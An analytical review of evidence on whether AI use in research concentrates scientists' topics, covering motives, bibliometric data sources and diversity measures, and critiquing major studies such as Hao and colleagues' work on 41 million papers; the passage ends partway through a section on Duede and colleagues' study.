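# Does a fashionable technology narrow the questions scientists ask? The case of AI and the evidence on topic concentration

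## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Scientists don't have enough time, money or staff to pursue every question, so they have to choose. As artificial intelligence (AI) has spread through laboratories, some scholars have come to suspect that researchers pick topics because AI works on them and attracts attention, rather than because the topics matter. They suspect that effort is therefore concentrating in a few areas while others get too little. This is a new dispute in the science of science, which uses data on papers, citations, grants and careers to study how people do research.

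AI is now an ordinary research tool. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of it every day and that the average saving is almost seven hours a week. Most of the group work at Google, which sells such tools. Much of scientists' AI use is chatbot help with prose or code, which has little to do with how the research itself works. For this dispute, an AI paper is one that uses AI as a research method, to collect or analyse its data.

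Papers that use AI are still a minority. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) used a language model to find descriptions of methods in the abstracts of 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024 and judge whether any of the methods was AI. Among works that report a method, the share using AI in 2024 was 10.7 percent in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4 percent in the life sciences, 3.8 percent in the health sciences and 2.8 percent in the social sciences and humanities. Abstracts leave out much of this use, though. When they ran a similar procedure on the full text of about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS One*, they found AI in 7.6 percent of them, compared with 2.1 percent from the abstracts alone. Their figures end in 2024, when AI use was still growing exponentially in nearly every field.

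The same paper contains perhaps the clearest statement of the suspicion. The researchers write that AI may open new areas of research, but can also narrow research if scholars start choosing topics overwhelmingly for the chance to use AI and share in its visibility, and no longer for their pertinence, interest and relevance. They raise this possibility in the introduction but do not test it, because publication records don't show motives. They do find that AI papers are concentrated in fewer topics than other papers, but they read this mostly as a sign that AI's potential is still untapped. They conclude with a warning against "hype-driven" concentrations of attention and funding, which they make conditional on variety being good for science.

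People who make the claim about visibility cite Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. The study, which later appeared in *Nature*, covers 41 million papers in the natural sciences and describes a conflict between what benefits individual scientists and what benefits science as a whole. But the abundance of data stood out as the factor steering AI toward some topics and away from others. A topic's earlier impact and its priority with funders were almost unrelated to how much scientists used AI on it. This counts against the suspicion that scientists choose topics for visibility, though less than it seems to, because the suspected reward comes from using AI. A scholar might expect an AI paper to draw notice even on a topic that had never drawn any.

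First-hand accounts give more direct evidence of motive. McGreivy writes in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* that he switched to machine learning in 2018, as a second-year doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton, before he had a project in mind. He thought AI might help his field, but his main reasons were higher salaries, better job prospects and prestige. He also noticed that senior people at his laboratory cared more about AI's fundraising potential than about technical questions. He writes that scientists in his position often assume AI will be the solution and then look for a problem. This is the testimony of one person whom the experience disappointed, but it does show that the motive exists.

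### Four links in a chain

The suspicion that a fashionable technology narrows the questions scientists ask combines four claims: a fashionable method brings extra reward, the reward changes which topics scientists choose, their changed choices concentrate effort and displace other work, and the concentration harms science. All four have to hold, and evidence for one does little to support the next.

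The visibility incentive is the extra citations, grants and jobs that a scholar expects a method to bring because it is in fashion. This expectation can steer people even where it is mistaken. Hao and colleagues report that researchers who adopt AI collect 4.84 times as many citations a year as those who do not, and come to lead research projects 1.37 years earlier. Some of that gap may reflect who takes up AI in the first place, but a doctoral student deciding what to learn sees the gap without seeing its causes.

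Scientists can be rewarded for using AI without changing their topics. A cardiologist who has spent twenty years on irregular heartbeats can run a neural network on the same recordings, gain citations and go on asking the same question. For the claim to hold, some scientists must be asking different questions from those they would otherwise have asked. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to direct evidence of this. It reports a survey, conducted in the summer of 2025, of 457 researchers who had published in the field's leading venues. Of these, 58 percent felt pressure to link their research to generative AI, or to collaborate with AI researchers, to stay relevant, make progress or secure funding. One wrote that in a project proposal "you MUST mention something about GenAI".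 Another feared that the field had become "a second-class AI community".

Those answers fit the argument well but only partly support it. Researchers may feel pressure without giving in to it, and may mention AI in a proposal without changing the project. The survey question also combines a change of topic with a change of collaborators. Software engineering is a special case because programmers everywhere now use generative AI, which makes it a proper subject for the field. Researchers in the field who turn to it may therefore be choosing it for its relevance.

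Crowding could mean topic concentration, where papers fall into few topics, or displacement, where work on one topic replaces work that people would have done on another. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, ten on each of ten topics. If AI helps it produce 20 more, all on one topic, that topic's share rises from 10 to 25 percent and the other nine still have ten papers each. If instead the total stays at 100 and the 20 papers come out of the other nine topics, those topics fall from 90 papers to 70. Concentration rises in both cases, but work on other topics falls only in the second. The distinction matters for AI because the tools save time that scientists can use for additional work. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed put most of their saved hours back into research, so they may be adding work rather than displacing it, although they also reported a tilt toward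 safer questions.

Scientists must also be moving toward the same topics. If AI drew one group to protein structures, another to weather and a third to medieval handwriting, fashion would still influence everyone's choice of topic, but the range of topics might even grow. James Evans, a University of Chicago sociologist who co-wrote the *Nature* study, told Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that it is fine if some people do it, but if everybody does, they end up competing over smaller and smaller gains in performance.

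The remaining link, that this concentration harms science, is the hardest to establish, because scientists sometimes gather around a method for the good reason that it has started to work. Evans thinks the present concentration is harmful. He told Riddle (2026), in the American public radio report *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, that it is a "public goods problem", in which each scientist acts sensibly but together they neglect new work on problems such as water scarcity and rare diseases. Riddle adds that the study, which analysed existing papers, cannot establish AI as the definitive cause.

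*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues more generally for variety, on the grounds that collective understanding depends on a division of labour among competing approaches. The paper grants that the narrowing is evidence about current tools, and that more capable systems might make up for it, for instance by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

When researchers crowd into one area, they can waste effort there as well as neglect other questions. McGreivy and his advisor reviewed research that used AI to solve the equations of fluid mechanics. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared the AI with a weak version of that method. Much of the work went into problems for which good methods already existed.

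### Three reasons for the same choice

A field may crowd into a few topics for reasons other than visibility. A tool may work on only some problems, or data may exist for only some. Both are forms of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easy to look rather than where the answer may be.

Imagine a laboratory that studies crop disease and has money for one more project. It has three candidates:

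- A blight of wheat leaves makes spots that a camera can see, and other groups have already put 200,000 labelled photographs of it online.
- A disease of cassava leaves makes spots just as plain, but nobody has photographed them in any number.
- A rot of cassava roots does more damage than either. It shows nothing above ground until the plant dies, and finding out how it spreads will take years of digging and field trials.

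The laboratory picks the wheat, trains a neural network to recognise the blight, and publishes.

A laboratory head might think root rot matters most, and have the staff to study it, but choose a neural network project because of the visibility incentive, having noticed that such papers draw citations and that the funder likes them. Another head might not care about fashion but want to use the laboratory's skill in image recognition, which rules out root rot because a photograph of a healthy-looking plant can't show a rotting root. A third might gladly study cassava leaf disease, on which the same network would work well, but be unable to wait three seasons for someone to collect the pictures.

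Different changes would lead each of these laboratory heads to switch topics. If AI papers stopped earning extra citations, the head who wanted visibility would turn to the root rot, while the other two would stay with wheat. If 200,000 photographs of cassava leaves went online, the head who lacked data could move to cassava, but nobody would have a new reason to study roots. The head whose laboratory depends on image recognition could study the root rot only if somebody invented a way to see it, perhaps a scanner that works through soil. A funder who wanted more research on cassava would have to know which of these heads it was dealing with.

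In practice, the two kinds of cause mix. Evans told Brown both that scientists have to think about the next grant and promotion and that AI draws them to fields that already have large, well-ordered data sets. The causes can also reinforce each other, because a topic with readily available data yields papers quickly, and papers are themselves a reward.

The claim also depends on the kind of AI. McGreivy's complaint covers special-purpose models, such as those that predict protein structures or solve equations, but not chatbots that help with grant proposals and background reading. A special-purpose model fits few problems, so its limits strongly influence which topics its users choose. A chatbot is some help with almost any project, so its users have less reason to change their question.

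### What publication records contain

All three heads would look the same in a catalogue of publications, where each would add one more AI paper on wheat blight. Most of the evidence in this dispute is nevertheless bibliometric, meaning that it is measured from publication records such as topics, authors and citations. Hao and colleagues and Castro-Torres and colleagues both used OpenAlex, a free bibliographic database run by a nonprofit organisation.

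OpenAlex holds a record for each "work", which may be an article, a book, a thesis or a data set, and links it to its authors, their institutions, the journal, the funders and the other works it cites. OpenAlex's *Key concepts* also describes how each work receives one of about 4,500 primary topics, which are grouped into 254 subfields, 26 fields and four domains. To create the topics, OpenAlex clustered works that often cite one another and had a language model name each cluster. It now uses a classifier to assign every work to one. A question so new that few works address it will have no cluster of its own, so the classifier will place those works under an older topic.

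The records have large gaps. Borrego and Urbano (2025) counted 271.3 million works in *OpenAlex* in November 2025 and found that 40 percent lacked an abstract and 64 percent had no references. Missing abstracts matter here because researchers usually identify AI papers from their abstracts, and publishers differ in whether they supply them. Elsevier and IEEE, a large engineering publisher, deposited no abstracts for 2023 and 2024 with Crossref, the registry from which OpenAlex takes much of its data. Cleaning the data cannot fill the most serious gap for the question of displacement, which is that a database of publications contains only projects that people finished and published, and omits those that laboratories considered and dropped.

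A citation normally shows that the citing author knew of a work, so citations are a reasonable measure of visibility, which is one thing the argument is about. They do not show that the citing author agreed with the work or even read it, or that the work was true or worth doing. Citation records can also be wrong. Borrego and Urbano describe a check of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9 percent of the references on record did not appear in the articles.

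Castro-Torres and colleagues are therefore unsure whether the quality of the work justifies any of the large citation gap between AI papers and others. McGreivy gives an example that supports their doubt. He had tried physics-informed neural networks, which use AI to solve physical equations, on plasmas and given up on them. The paper that introduced the method had 14,000 citations when he wrote. A later paper on how the method fails had nearly a thousand, and every paper that cites the original to warn against it also adds to the original's count.

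## How do researchers measure the range of topics in science?

To test whether AI narrows research, researchers measure how widely a set of papers ranges across topics, then compare AI papers with others, or recent papers with older ones. The several measures they use can disagree, partly because range has more than one component. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), following a scheme that Stirling published in 2007, distinguishes variety (how many topics there are), balance (how evenly the papers are spread among them) and disparity (how different the topics are from one another). A field with many topics has high variety but low balance if most of its papers are on one of them. It has low disparity if its topics are closely related, like ten kinds of heart disease.

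### Counting papers by topic

The most direct approach is to sort papers into topics and count the papers in each. A field such as the study of crop diseases might publish 100 papers a year on ten topics. If the papers were spread evenly, each topic would get ten, but in a lopsided year the counts might be 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The simplest measure is the share of papers in the five largest topics, which is 50 percent in the even year and 85 percent in the lopsided one. Castro-Torres and colleagues used this share to compare AI papers with others. It is easy to understand but ignores how papers are spread within the top five topics and among the rest. A field with 17 papers on each of five topics and three on each of the other five would also score 85 percent, though no single topic dominates it.

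Shannon entropy takes every topic into account. Multiply each topic's share of the papers, p, by the natural logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

H is highest, at ln K, when all K topics have the same share. For ten topics, that maximum is 2.303. Dividing H by ln K gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0, when one topic has every paper, to 1. It is 1 in the even year and about 0.78 in the lopsided year, where H is 1.807. Raising e to the power H gives the equivalent number of equal-sized topics, which is easier to picture. For the lopsided year, it is about six.

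Entropy can also measure the mix of topics within a single document. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of education research proposals, calculates it for each proposal, so a high value means that the proposal mixes many topics. Unlike entropy across a set of papers, this doesn't measure topic concentration, because every proposal would score high even if they all mixed the same ten topics in the same proportions.

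The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly papers are divided among topics. Researchers compare every topic with every topic, including itself, average the differences in number of papers, and divide by twice the average number of papers per topic. In the lopsided year, the average difference is 10.6 papers and the average topic has 10, so the coefficient is 10.6 / 20, or 0.53. The even year scores 0. Unlike entropy, the Gini coefficient rises as papers become more concentrated.

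All three numbers depend on who drew up the list of topics. Suppose the topic with 40 papers is wheat blight, and a cataloguer splits it into four topics of ten papers each, one for each of four fungi. The field now has 13 topics and looks much more varied on all three measures, although the papers are the same.

| Measure | Even year | Lopsided year | Lopsided year, largest topic split in four |
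|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the top five topics | 50% | 85% | 60% |
| Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Researchers use different lists of topics, even when they start from the same catalogue. Hao and colleagues sorted papers into 1,883 topics for one analysis. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning across the sciences, used all 4,516 topics in OpenAlex and found at least one paper from its collection in 4,453 of them. That is almost complete variety, but a topic counts even if it has only one paper, so the figure doesn't measure balance, or how evenly the papers are spread across topics.

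Results also depend on whether researchers count topics that have no papers. If a field has 100 topics and its AI papers are spread evenly across ten, their normalised entropy is 1 if researchers divide by ln 10, counting only the topics with papers, and 0.5 if they divide by ln 100, counting all of them. Castro-Torres and colleagues point out that fields also differ in how many topics they have. In a field with only eight, the top five must hold at least 62.5 percent of the papers. Comparing AI papers with other papers in the same field, using the same topic list, is safer than comparing one field with another.

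Small sets of papers also look concentrated simply because they are small. Twenty papers can cover at most 20 topics, so their top five topics hold at least a quarter of them. Two thousand papers spread evenly over 100 topics would have a top-five share of 5 percent. This matters for AI research because the 310,957 AI papers that Hao and colleagues identified were only 0.75 percent of their collection. Researchers can correct for this by repeatedly drawing samples of equal size from AI papers and other papers.

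### Milojević's quotas

Hao and colleagues took that remedy from earlier work on titles. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) introduced "cognitive extent", the number of different phrases in the titles of a fixed number of articles. A phrase is a run of words between punctuation marks or general words such as "study" and "using". If it has more than three words, only the last three count, so two kinds of scanning tunnelling microscopy count as one concept.

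Each sample had a quota of 10,000 phrases, or roughly 3,000 articles, because a larger literature would otherwise contain more different phrases simply by being larger. But if the quota is too small, nearly all the phrases are different whether the field is broad or narrow, and the count stops rising in proportion to the true range. Milojević found this flattening in physics with quotas of 3,000 phrases and had to correct for it.

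Milojević applied the method to 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. During the Second World War the number of physics papers fell fivefold but their cognitive extent did not fall, as one would hope from a measure of range that does not depend on volume. The method was also sensitive enough to reveal a database error. A jump in astronomy for 1963 came from 46 articles in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that the database had filed under an astronomy journal. Milojević warns against comparing one field's extent with another's, because fields differ in how they word their titles.

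A group of papers can be narrow in itself and still widen the field it joins, so a test that Milojević ran on physics papers is worth repeating on AI papers. Milojević found that papers by teams of more than 100 authors had only 35 percent of the extent of papers by single authors. The large teams could still have been working on subjects that nobody else touched, so Milojević replaced some of the single-author papers in a sample with papers from large teams. The count of phrases fell immediately, whereas it would have risen at first if the large teams had been adding subjects of their own.

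### Embeddings and knowledge extent

Counting topics ignores disparity, or how different the topics are, so two kinds of wheat blight add as much to the count as wheat blight and black holes. Embeddings provide a way to measure these differences. A language model converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, which serve as coordinates. Papers with similar texts get similar coordinates, so the distance between two papers indicates how much they differ. Hao and colleagues used SPECTER 2.0, a model trained on scientific papers and their citations, which gives each paper 768 coordinates.

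Their main measure, knowledge extent, takes three steps. Average the coordinates of all the papers in a sample to find its centre, c. Measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from each paper, p, to the centre. Keep the largest:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad KE = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Knowledge extent uses only the largest distance from the centre, so a single paper determines its value. If the four outermost papers in a sample of 1,000 lie at distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, knowledge extent is 3.0. Removing the farthest paper lowers it to about 1.2, a fall of 60 percent.

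Measuring extent by the farthest paper also makes sample size critical. If one paper in every thousand is a far outlier, a random sample of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of containing one, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. A larger group would therefore show a larger extent even if its papers were no more varied. To guard against this, Hao and colleagues draw 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others in each discipline, repeat the draw 1,000 times and compare the medians. The repetition also keeps one extreme paper from deciding the result. But each draw still yields only the distance of its farthest paper, so the method compares extremes, and most papers barely affect the result.

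*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses the mean distance to the centre instead. Removing the outlier from the sample above would change that mean by about two thousandths. But a small group of papers on a truly distant subject can also have little effect on the mean, and those papers may be what a worried reader wants to know about.

Neither distance measures the number of topics. Hao and colleagues report that knowledge extent is 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and their abstract describes this as a shrinking "volume" of topics, but their formula gives a radius. A radius 5 percent smaller does not mean 5 percent fewer topics, because a field could abandon a hundred topics near its centre without changing the radius, or abandon one remote topic and shrink the radius a lot. Converting the figure into a volume does not work either. A circle with a radius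 5 percent smaller has about 10 percent less area, and a sphere has about 14 percent less volume. In 768 dimensions, the same reduction in radius would leave almost no volume, which does not describe what happened to research.

The centre of a set of papers can also mislead, because averaging hides many of the differences between them. In a test with 100 topics, *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) replaced the papers in a set with others on the same topic and compared the two centres by cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way. After every paper had been replaced, the similarity was still 0.88. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* also tracks how far each field's centre has moved since 2010, and a small movement could occur even with a large turnover of papers.

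An embedding measure also combines the different components of range in one number. Su and colleagues built collections of 10,000 items and tested whether 21 embedding measures ranked them correctly. They changed one component at a time, for instance by raising the number of topics from 10 to 50. None of the measures responded to only one component. The popular choice, the average distance between pairs of items, did worse than several alternatives, and much worse on sentences from Wikipedia than on artificial data. The results might differ for whole papers. Still, a fall in such a measure could mean that topics have vanished, that papers have bunched up on a few of them, or that the topics have moved closer together.

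The measured range of topics also depends on the choice of model. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, ran ten models on 500,000 publications from OpenAlex and used the angles between papers to compare how widely 26 disciplines spread out. For 80.6 percent of the 325 pairs of disciplines, at least two models disagreed about which discipline was more spread out, however the papers were drawn. Many of these disagreements were over tiny differences. The share fell to 29.5 percent when only differences of more than 5 percent were counted, and to 5.8 percent when only those of more than 10 percent were counted. Measuring the angles from the average of all the papers also reversed many of the results.

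These comparisons were between disciplines, and a comparison of AI papers with others in the same discipline may well vary less from model to model. But a gap of just under 5 percent is small enough for the choice of model to matter. Hao and colleagues' result held when they used cosine instead of Euclidean distance, and when they used 135 dimensions instead of 768. Both checks started from SPECTER 2.0's coordinates, though, so they cannot show what another model would have given.

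### Comparing vocabularies

It is possible to compare papers' words without either a topic list or an embedding. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, describe each paper by the share of its text that each word or scientific term takes up. They then measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between two papers:

$$d = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

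Here p and q are the shares of term i in the two papers, and m is their average. The distance is 0 when the papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 when they have no term in common. If each paper uses two terms equally often and the papers have one term in common, the distance is 0.71. The diversity of a field is the average distance between its papers. A set of 100,000 papers contains about five billion pairs, so Bekkerman and colleagues sample 10,000 random pairs a year for words and 100,000 for terms.

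To apply this to the crop-disease field, assume that papers on the same topic use identical terms and that papers on different topics share none. Every distance is then 0 or 1, and the average is the chance that two random papers are on different topics. It is 0.91 in the even year and 0.78 in the lopsided one. Splitting wheat blight into four topics wouldn't change the average, because it doesn't depend on a list of topics. In practice, averages are close to 1 because two random papers share almost no terms, so even a real change in topics may change the average only slightly.

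The number of papers matters less here than it does for knowledge extent, because a smaller sample makes an average noisier without biasing it. The length of the papers can matter, though, because longer texts have more chances to use the same words. Bekkerman and colleagues found that papers grew markedly longer in 2020 and 2021.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measure how unequally keywords are used in computer science abstracts. From each abstract they take the ten words with the highest TF-IDF scores, meaning words that are frequent in that abstract but rare in others. They count how often each keyword occurs in a year and calculate the Gini coefficient of the counts, which is high when a few keywords account for most of the occurrences.

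Growth can raise the Gini coefficient without any loss of variety. If a field has ten keywords that each occur ten times, its coefficient is 0. If the same ten occur just as often the next year and ten new ones appear once each, the coefficient rises to 0.41, although the field has lost no keywords and gained ten. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with five, ten or fifteen keywords per abstract, but that check does not address growth. Drawing the same number of abstracts from every year would help, as it does for the other measures.

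### When papers share a method but not a subject

A paper on cassava leaves and a paper on galaxies may both mention neural networks, training data and accuracy. Any measure based on text will then place them closer together than their subjects warrant. This is a particular problem when comparing AI papers with other papers, because researchers usually identify AI papers by the AI words in their titles and abstracts. The AI papers therefore share vocabulary because of how they were selected, which may explain some of their apparent narrowness.

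If every paper in the crop-disease example devoted half its terms to the same method, papers on different topics would be 0.71 apart instead of 1. The average distance in the even year would fall from 0.91 to 0.64, below the lopsided year's score without the shared terms. Standard journal text also lowers the distances, so Bekkerman and colleagues had to filter out 105 stock phrases.

Topic lists only partly separate what a paper studies from the method it uses. Hao and colleagues found "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" among the most prominent topics of AI papers in medicine, but this topic names a method and can include papers on quite different illnesses.

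Before counting, Milojević removed 581 common English words from titles, plus 168 more general words from physics titles, such as "method" and "measurement", and 253 from astronomy titles. Removing only half of these extra words gave the same trends. To be useful for studying AI, such a list would have to include AI vocabulary, and someone would have to decide whether "image segmentation" is a method or a subject.

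*Embedding or bridging?* (2026) uses a language model to describe each paper's main research task from its title and abstract, then embeds that description instead of the original text. In a check of 100 papers, 93 of the descriptions captured the central problem accurately and the rest were vaguer. The study then scores how new each problem is by its average distance from the 20 most similar papers of the previous five years in the same field. However, it embeds the full titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, so it removes words about methods from only one side of the comparison.

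## Do papers that use AI cover fewer topics?

Papers that use AI are more alike than papers that don't. Two large studies, one of the natural sciences and one of scholarship as a whole, found this in nearly every field they covered. Some of the similarity probably comes from shared vocabulary rather than shared subjects. Even if papers that use AI do cover fewer topics, their field as a whole may not.

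### Forty-one million papers in the natural sciences

Hao and colleagues began with 66 million English-language papers from journals and conferences between 1980 and 2025. They kept the 41.3 million in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers often develop AI instead of applying it.

To find the AI papers, the researchers trained BERT, a language model, in two rounds. They first trained it to distinguish papers in eight AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers. They then used it to search the database for more venues that publish mostly AI work, and trained it again on papers from those venues. One version of the model used titles and another used abstracts, and the researchers averaged the two results. The combined model flagged 310,957 papers. Because the examples of AI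 papers came from AI venues, the model probably favours papers with similar wording, which would increase the vocabulary that the flagged papers share.

Twelve experts checked the model on 1,320 papers, with three experts judging each one. They nearly always agreed. Measured against their majority verdict, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged papers that use AI, with recall, the share of papers using AI that the model flags. For example, the model wrongly flagged a geology paper because of the words "deep" and "representing", although "deep" referred to uncertainty, not deep learning.

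The score may not hold for the whole collection. Hao and colleagues describe the 1,320 papers as a random sample, but if AI papers are 0.75 percent of the total, a random sample of that size would contain only about ten, too few for a reliable score. If the sample had a larger share of AI papers than the collection, precision in the collection must be lower, because it has proportionally more ordinary papers that could be flagged by mistake. Mislabeling one ordinary paper in a thousand would put about 41,000 wrong papers in the AI group, or 13 percent of it.

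The median knowledge extent, or distance from the centre of a sample of papers to the farthest paper in it, was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for others. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields. AI papers also had lower entropy in every discipline.

The differences between AI papers and other papers in the same discipline are statistically significant, but the tests treat each of the 1,000 random samples as an observation, and researchers can draw as many samples as they like. The tests therefore rule out luck in the sampling, but not bias in the two pools the samples were drawn from.

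Publication dates could cause such a bias. The share of biology papers that use AI rose about fifty-fold between 1980 and 2025, so AI papers are mostly recent, while the other papers are spread over 45 years in which subjects and terms changed. Hao and colleagues do not report matching the groups by year. But they repeated the comparison on the 4.8 million papers from 2023 onward, and AI papers again had the smaller extent and the lower entropy. They got the same result from the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science, a more selective database. The gap also remained when they compared AI papers with others on topics with similar earlier impact, funding or available data.

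Odd records are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Publication databases hold reviews, letters, editorials and corrections as well as research papers. In their citation analysis, Hao and colleagues tested the effect of such items by removing them, which cut the number of papers by 9.26 percent. They do not report doing the same for knowledge extent, which depends on the single farthest paper in a sample of 1,000. That paper could easily be an editorial or a misfiled record, and the model would rarely flag one as an AI paper, so these items may inflate the extent of the non-AI group. The 90th percentile of distances, which *Embedding or bridging?* uses to measure the range of works that a paper cites, would be much less sensitive to them. The lower entropy of AI papers counts against this explanation, since one outlier barely affects entropy, but Hao and colleagues' methods section gives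 no formula for the entropy measure.

### The papers that cite AI papers

Hao and colleagues also examined how often papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other. Their measure, follow-on engagement, is the number of citations among the papers citing a work, divided by the number possible. If 11 papers cite a work, they form 55 pairs, and in each pair the later paper could have cited the earlier one. If 11 of those 55 citations exist, follow-on engagement is 20 percent.

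Among the papers that cite a given work, the ratio of citations between them to possible pairs was 22 percent lower for AI papers than for other papers. A ratio of 10 percent, for example, would become 7.8 percent. Hao and colleagues infer that scientists gather around a popular AI paper without building on one another's work the way they would in an emerging field. But the ratio also tends to fall as a work becomes popular. If 11 papers cite a work and each cites one of the others on average, there are 11 citations among 55 pairs, a ratio of 20 percent. With 21 papers, there are 21 citations among 210 pairs, and the ratio is 10 percent. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, and Hao and colleagues do not mention comparing works with equal numbers of citations in their published method. Popularity could therefore explain some of the 22 percent difference.

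However, the researchers also found that the papers citing an AI paper spread 3.46 percent wider than those citing other papers, measured by the distance from the cited work to the farthest paper that cites it. The difference was significant in 30 of 32 comparisons, though at a lenient threshold. They conclude that AI research is not made narrow by the range of work that each AI paper inspires. The spread is probably wider because many AI papers offer a technique as well as a finding. For example, people who want to outline cells or craters might cite a program that outlines tumours in scans. A narrow set of AI papers could thus lead to a wide range of later research.

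Citations to AI papers are also more unequal. The Gini coefficient was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for others, and the top 22 percent of AI papers received 80 percent of the citations. These figures measure how concentrated citations are on particular papers, not on topics. Scientists could write about many topics and still cite mostly the same few papers.

Hao and colleagues argue that the crowding leads to duplicated work. They compared 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. In about 52 million of the pairs, one paper also cites the other. The unlinked pairs were typically 18 percent farther apart than the linked ones, but the closest unlinked pairs were 77 percent closer together than the closest linked pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that scientists unaware of one another sometimes do nearly the same research, and they call popular topics in AI research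 "lonely crowds".

The evidence for this is thin. There were ten times as many unlinked pairs as linked ones, and a larger set tends to have a lower minimum distance. The closest unlinked pairs might also include duplicate records, or a conference paper and its later journal version, which would look like overlapping research but are the same study. And the comparison is between linked and unlinked pairs, not between AI papers and others. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) measures crowding more directly. It calculates the average distance from each paper to its 50 nearest neighbours, and the share of those neighbours that involve AI, so the result depends on every paper rather than on a single close pair.

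### 227 million works sorted by topic

*Nature* does not seem to have published a formal comment on Hao and colleagues' study. Castro-Torres and colleagues do criticise work that selects a few fields, saying it misses how much fields differ. Their own study covers 46 fields from all parts of scholarship.

Castro-Torres and colleagues had a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, copy out the sentences about methods from each abstract, then judge only those sentences. This should exclude most commentaries and other works that mention AI without using it. The approach comes closer to finding papers that use AI as a research method than having a model judge each paper by its overall wording.

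Five people checked the results on 911 abstracts, with three reading each one. Measured against the labels they agreed on, the model's precision in recognising AI was 83.0 percent and its recall 96.2 percent. The coders then reconciled their labels with the model's, which raised the figures to 85.8 and 97.9 percent. Part of that rise is to be expected when people revise their labels after seeing the model's. Recall was probably overestimated even before this step, because the researchers chose about a third of the abstracts from those the model had already labelled as AI, a far larger share than in the full collection.

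Castro-Torres and colleagues also appear to have swapped the labels on their two error rates. A precision of 85.8 percent and a recall of 97.9 percent imply nearly eight false positives for every false negative, but they report false negatives at 6.7 percent and false positives at 0.88 percent. They argue from this that they are unlikely to have overstated AI use. If the labels are swapped, about one in seven of the works they count as using AI does not. Some of the errors were reviews that discuss AI without applying it. Others came from abbreviations, such as "AI" for autoinducer, a molecule that bacteria use as a signal.

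They then compared three groups of works: those using AI, those using other methods and those whose abstracts describe no method. In most fields, the share of works in the top five topics was about 20 percentage points higher for works using AI than for the others. Normalised entropy was lower too. Works using other methods were about as diverse as those whose abstracts describe no method, so describing a method does not by itself seem to narrow the range of topics.

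The small number of AI papers can't explain a gap of 20 points. Even a small field such as dentistry has hundreds of thousands of works, and thousands of papers are enough to cover many topics. Publication dates may matter more. Castro-Torres and colleagues adjusted their other comparisons for year, language and type of publication, but they did not adjust their topic shares. AI works are mostly recent, and some topics, such as COVID-19, barely existed for most of the period, which began in the early 2000s.

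The gap was smaller, though in the same direction, in computer science, education, agricultural and biological sciences and, to a lesser extent, nursing. The obvious explanation for computer science is that AI papers make up so much of the field that they can hardly avoid resembling it. By 2024, 23.5 percent of computer science works that reported a method used AI. This would fit the researchers' view that AI research is narrow because scientists have yet to apply AI widely. But widespread use cannot explain the smaller gap in education or the agricultural and biological sciences, where fewer than 1 percent of works that reported a method used AI in 2024.

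The list of topics may widen the gap, because OpenAlex built it from clusters of citations, and AI papers share many of their references. Almost 75 percent of the works using AI cited at least one work from computer science, compared with fewer than 30 percent of the others. If the list includes a topic for machine learning in medical imaging, AI papers on livers, lungs and bones would all go into it, while papers on the same organs without AI would fall into three topics. The AI papers would look three times as concentrated, although they covered just as many organs. Castro-Torres and colleagues do not report whether the top five topics for AI works are subjects or techniques. Counting each kind would help a lot in determining how much of the gap is real.

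### Spreading across journals but staying apart

In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) looked at AI in 77 million papers published from 1985 to 2022 in 20 fields, including the humanities. They counted a paper as "AI-engaged" if its abstract contained at least one term from a list of AI keywords. Experts had checked the list for ambiguous terms and dropped "ML", for instance, because it can also stand for millilitre. Nearly 9 percent of papers in 2022 were AI-engaged. Duede and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot separate papers that use AI from papers that develop it or only discuss it.

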